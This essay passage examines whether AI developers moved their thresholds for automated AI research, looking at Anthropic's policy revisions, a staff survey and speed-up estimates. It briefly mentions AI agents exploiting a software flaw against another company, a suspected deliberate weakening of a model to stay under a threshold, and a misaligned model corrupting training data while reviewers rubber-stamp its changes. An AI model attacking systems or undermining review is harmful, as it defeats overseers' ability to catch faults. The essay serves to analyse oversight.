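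The best-documented reason for the lack of panic is that people still directed and reviewed the work. Pichai said in 2024 that engineers reviewed and accepted the code, Amodei included a similar qualification in his 2025 forecast, and Marcus relied on the point that humans were in control in his reply to Anthropic. This reason was sensible in 2025 but became weaker in 2026, as agents worked alone for longer and automated systems took over more of the reviewing. Most of the public had no way to see this change.

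The coding also did no visible harm. Faulty AI-written code looks much like faulty human code, and nobody can point to the damage from a model that arrives three months early. The agents in the Hugging Face attack relied on the same skill that had seemed harmless when used to write software, since exploiting a software flaw requires understanding code. Their use of it against another company drew a response within days.

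Enjoying the benefits of AI does not seem to have kept people from worrying about it. AI company employees were among the heaviest users of these tools, and more than a thousand of them signed the July letter. Developers in METR's second trial did avoid tasks they would have had to do without AI, and one Anthropic employee quoted in the June essay described the change as "a crazy adventure". But some of those who benefited had more personal misgivings. A second employee told Anthropic that asking Claude for help meant one less small favour between colleagues, and a third said that on good days nothing they did seemed to matter.

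Distrust of the companies clearly played a part, because critics said so in both 2025 and 2026. It doesn't always reduce alarm, however. Giansiracusa distrusted Anthropic and saw little cause for concern, whereas Khanna distrusted the companies and wanted to ban self-improving AI. If distrust had been the main obstacle, METR's findings should also have changed more minds than they did. (Anthropic's redactions may explain part of that, since readers still had to trust somebody.)

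### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, offers a social explanation. It starts from an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when seated with two actors who ignored it. People look to others to judge whether there is an emergency while trying to appear calm themselves, so everyone sees calm faces.

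Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. It is useful because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He argued that no development in AI would have this effect. People would see one impressive result after another, each open to a reassuring interpretation, and would stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end.

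The response to AI-written code fits Yudkowsky's argument well. Neither Copilot, Altman's announcement of a takeoff nor the passing of the halfway mark at Google made it respectable to call for a slowdown. The events of July 2026 fit the argument less well. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later became chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Yudkowsky had described a fire alarm as doing almost exactly that. Within two months, the heads of competing companies were saying in public that the industry should slow down, so the idea had become acceptable at least among them.

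But the letter worked as an alarm mainly inside the industry, and people had to collect its signatures one at a time. There was also no agreed response to it, whereas people who hear a fire alarm leave the building without first debating how large the fire is. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he saw a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion and wanted to slow it down. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

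## Was the threshold moved?

People stayed calm for years while AI took over the writing of code, then became alarmed about automated research. That sequence invites the suspicion that someone moved the line as AI approached it. Set out as an argument, the charge runs like this:

1. People who warned about self-improvement named AI writing AI as a point for alarm.
2. AI now writes most of the code for its successors.
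3. The response fell short of what those people had urged.
4. Companies and commentators now say that the real condition is the full automation of research.
5. Therefore, they moved the threshold.

The charge that "they" moved the threshold is unclear about who "they" are. Someone moves a threshold by setting a condition and then demanding a harder one once the first is met or nearly met. If Tegmark sets one condition and Anthropic sets a harder one, the two disagree, but neither has moved a threshold. The charge could be true of the companies and false of the people who warned, so each group needs a separate test.

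### The people who warned

The argument seems strong only if "AI writing AI" changes meaning between the first premise and the second. If the phrase means that AI designs better AI, the first premise is true of nearly everyone from Good onwards, but the second doesn't show that their condition has been met, because an agent can write all the code for a design that people chose. If it means that AI writes the code, the second premise does show that the condition has been met, but the first rests almost entirely on Tegmark.

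The best reply to the charge is therefore that autonomous design was the condition from the start. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, gives a version of it to Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*. He denies that writing 80 per cent of a company's code amounts to genuine recursive self-improvement. A truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself, whereas people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. He also thinks AI is too poor a judge of its own results, so an unsupervised loop might stall after one round. (Yang was about to start work at OpenAI, which doesn't make him wrong.)

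In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, the blogger akiranin reaches a similar view with a different argument. He argues that software is mostly engineering while AI research is about half theory, and that an excellent programmer may lack the mathematics needed to develop intuitions about neural networks.

This reply works for Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but not for Tegmark, who did name coding. However, Tegmark said in 2023 that companies had already broken his rule, and he didn't replace it with a harder one. His case supports a different complaint, that companies ignored a warning. The third premise fits that complaint well, because he wanted developers to slow down and they sped up. The response the other writers urged at the point of autonomous design wasn't yet due, although those who wanted precautions in place beforehand could fairly say that developers were late.

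The reply is also less reassuring than it seems, because Yang was describing what models couldn't do in June 2026. By November, METR was reporting Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. Even if people still choose the goals, that could change with little warning.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than thirty years, puts the decisive point later still. He told Schlak that the true leap will begin once AI can find its way around the physical world as well as a person can, because robots could then build more robots. akiranin adds that even a model that designed its successor without people might soon reach a plateau. These are reasonable views about what a runaway would take. But the charge of moving the threshold could come true in future if people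 who now call autonomous design the real condition switched to Schmidhuber's condition once AI had met theirs.

akiranin describes a habit of this kind in AI testing. Researchers introduce an "impossible" benchmark, every model fails it, models approach full marks a few months later, and researchers write a harder one. That is harmless when the aim is to measure progress, since a test that every model passes measures nothing. It is less innocent when somebody has promised to act on the result.

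The wider public never set a threshold that it could later move. Most people heard about AI-written code as news about jobs and profits. akiranin, for example, started to want a threshold only in 2026, after reading Jack Clark's forecast for 2028. He would like to ban work on recursive self-improvement, or at least make it illegal without public disclosure, because he thinks a small group shouldn't decide the future for eight billion people.

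### The companies' revisions

Companies did set thresholds, write them down and then change them, so the charge is most serious against them. The dates show how close models were to the old tests each time:

| Revision | Change to the AI research test | Where the models stood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Replication becomes a mere checkpoint; a research threshold appears | Claude wrote a few per cent of the company's code |
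| Anthropic, March 2025 | The research threshold becomes two levels | Claude's time horizon was about an hour |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical goes from autonomous research to a superhuman scientist or a fivefold pace | Claude Code, a rival's agent, was two months old |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The lower level goes, which leaves only dramatic acceleration | The usual tests could no longer rule out the lower level |
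| Anthropic, April 2026 | The comparison is now with progress without AI; full replacement of researchers also counts | Staff had just reported a median fourfold uplift |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None to either research level | AI wrote three quarters of Google's new code, up from half |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The pace must also be double the fastest earlier rate | Private figures for models up to 15 July implied a factor of 1.97 |

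The first three revisions are weak evidence that companies moved the threshold as their models approached it. The tasks in Anthropic's 2023 test took an expert two to eight hours and were far beyond what Claude could reliably do in October 2024. OpenAI made its upper level harder to reach, but its models were probably far from both the old and new versions. Google DeepMind is a counterexample because it kept both definitions while the share of its code written by AI rose by half.

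Anthropic had faced the same kind of accusation before. In 2023, it promised to define its ASL-4 level by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that the company had just released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy did give thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered tests for early warning signs.

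The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is some evidence against the claim that Anthropic dropped the promise "quietly". It records that the company did so on 31 March 2025, because dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in groups that match the levels. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but only about two months before it would have had to keep the promise.

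### A test replaced as models neared it

The best evidence for the charge comes from February 2026. Anthropic had published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 by the 6th, and the new policy took effect on the 24th. Between those dates, the old test was visibly failing. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the system card, notes that an experimental harness let the model speed up a program 427-fold on one task. The task's threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold gain with about 40 hours of expert work.

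Most of Anthropic's automated tests were no longer useful, so it relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

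The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under ASL-3, but thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down. (He added that every other company's system was worse.)

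Anthropic was struggling to show that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, and within three weeks it had dropped that threshold. The timing looks bad, but two facts count against the suspicion that Anthropic did this to escape the threshold's requirements. Rewriting a whole policy takes much longer than 18 days, so Anthropic must have begun before the system card came out, though perhaps not before it could foresee the test results. It also had little to gain from escaping the lower level, which required only ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks of misaligned models. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage on 10 February.

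Opus 4.6 probably hadn't passed the old test anyway. METR agreed that the model couldn't automate research. Six months later, Anthropic's index still classed none of its research work as fully autonomous, which suggests that an entry-level researcher would have been hard to replace fully even then.

The July revision also came at an awkward time, a week before the date on which Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. The revision made the test harder to meet. If AI doubles the pace but only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, that counts as a doubling under the April wording but not under the July wording. The April version also required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, while the July version requires that this seem likely.

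However, the extra condition made no difference on METR's later figures. Taken literally, they imply that Anthropic's pace was about 1.6 times what it would have been without AI, which also fails the April test.

### What crossing the line would require

The threshold's definition matters less than what Anthropic promised to do if it was crossed. Until February 2026, a dramatic acceleration would have required Anthropic to have safeguards stronger than ASL-3 in place or to pause. The new policy left this upper threshold roughly where it was but dropped the general promise to pause.

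Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objects that Anthropic can change the new policy whenever it likes, so readers can only trust the company. GovAI's initial reaction was also "rather negative", though it stresses that Anthropic didn't lower any existing precaution and promised to match competitors' precautions where they were better and had a similar cost.

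An earlier post, also called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who was not at the company when it made the original commitments, argued for the policy change. He regards specific commitments as a mistake and prefers public goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The old text had warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

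That is a fair answer to anyone who took the promise as unconditional, but it is less convincing as an account of what happened in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that the situation the company feared, a pause by one developer alone, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic used its way out of the promise early because it expected to need it.

The burden of proof also shifted. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. Since February 2026, the research threshold has counted as met once the company "determines" that it is. This mattered in November, when Anthropic estimated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that progress had become 1.88 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic recalculated the estimate 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or more. An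 estimate of 1.88 could hardly have counted as far below 2 under the older rule, but under the newer one the company could decide that the model fell short.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi writes that readers are "being gaslit" about that decision. He thinks Mythos 5.2 should count as past the threshold, and finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model to keep it below 2, since METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. He is right that the numbers don't justify confidence, but his suspicion about motive is weaker. Anthropic had also limited an earlier public model's abilities in AI research, so this was its general practice. And if Anthropic had weakened Mythos 5.2 to avoid the threshold, it would have had little reason to announce, a day after releasing the model, that it had met the threshold anyway.

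That announcement is the best evidence against the charge. A company that moves a threshold to avoid crossing it doesn't usually then announce that it has crossed it, especially based on a forecast it could have kept private. But by then the announcement didn't oblige Anthropic to stop, and hiding the forecast from investors could have been costly. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic hadn't put the threshold out of reach, but it does little to show that the company kept its original promise. The charge is wrong about most of the people who gave warnings. Anthropic did change the consequences of crossing the threshold and the burden of proof, but it is much less clear that it moved the threshold itself.

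### Hard cases

Changing a definition is no fault if the old one gives wrong answers, and a few awkward cases show which definitions do.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, then use the current version to produce the next. The old compiler generates every instruction in its successor, so its code share is 100 per cent if we count machine code. Suppose the programmers add an optimization that makes compiled programs 20 per cent faster. Compiling the new source code with the old compiler gives a compiler that applies the optimization to other programs but still runs at the old speed itself. Compiling the same source again with the new compiler gives one that also runs faster. A third round produces an identical compiler, so the gains stop until a person has another idea. Bostrom's crossover handles this case best because it depends on who drives the improvement,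 and here people do.

Years before coding agents, researchers had programs that searched automatically for neural-network designs. Such a program proposes a design, trains it, scores it and uses the score to choose the next proposal. Nobody picks the individual designs, so on a loose reading of "AI designs AI", the threshold was crossed in the 2010s. This is a problem for the reply that autonomous design was always the condition, because "design" needs a definition too. In these searches, people choose the building blocks and how designs are scored, and the winning network might recognise images but can't run a better search. An open-ended algorithm, as Schlak explains the term, would look for harder problems on its own and learn from each one. OpenAI's 2023 test rightly excludes these searches because it required open-ended, novel research.

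If AI wrote 99 per cent of a company's code without speeding up progress, a rule based on code share would be triggered, but one based on speed wouldn't. Speed is the better guide if the worry is runaway improvement. But the company would depend on software that few of its employees had read closely, and a misaligned model would have many chances to interfere. A company that tracked only speed would miss this danger, which Anthropic covers with a separate threshold for misaligned AI.

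**AI that writes 10 per cent of the code but makes every research decision.** In this company, people write most of the code to the AI's specifications, so the low code share is falsely reassuring. Anthropic's test of full replacement also misses this case, because the company still needs its engineers. A speed test would detect it only if the AI made better decisions than the people it replaced. Bostrom's crossover again comes closest, though it is hard to measure. METR raises the reverse case, in which AI carries out all the research while people control its direction, and expects that this could still bring a massive acceleration. Both cases count against any definition that requires AI to take over every human task.

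People can approve every change without understanding it. If ten reviewers had to approve 2,000 changes in an eight-hour day, each change would get 2.4 minutes. Under a strict definition of full automation, the loop would wrongly count as open because every change still needs a signature. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warned in Cybernews that engineers can become "rubber stamps" in this way. He would judge oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is.

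None of the companies' thresholds measures how long people take to notice a fault in a model's work, but this delay suits the case better than the measures they do use, especially when compared with the time between models. If Anthropic's engineers needed eight weeks to notice that a model was corrupting training data, the model would already have helped to build its successor at the company's recent pace of a new model every six weeks. If they needed only two weeks, they could still step in before the next model was finished. A company could estimate the delay by planting harmless faults in its agents' work and timing how long reviewers take to find them, though it could plant only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought of.
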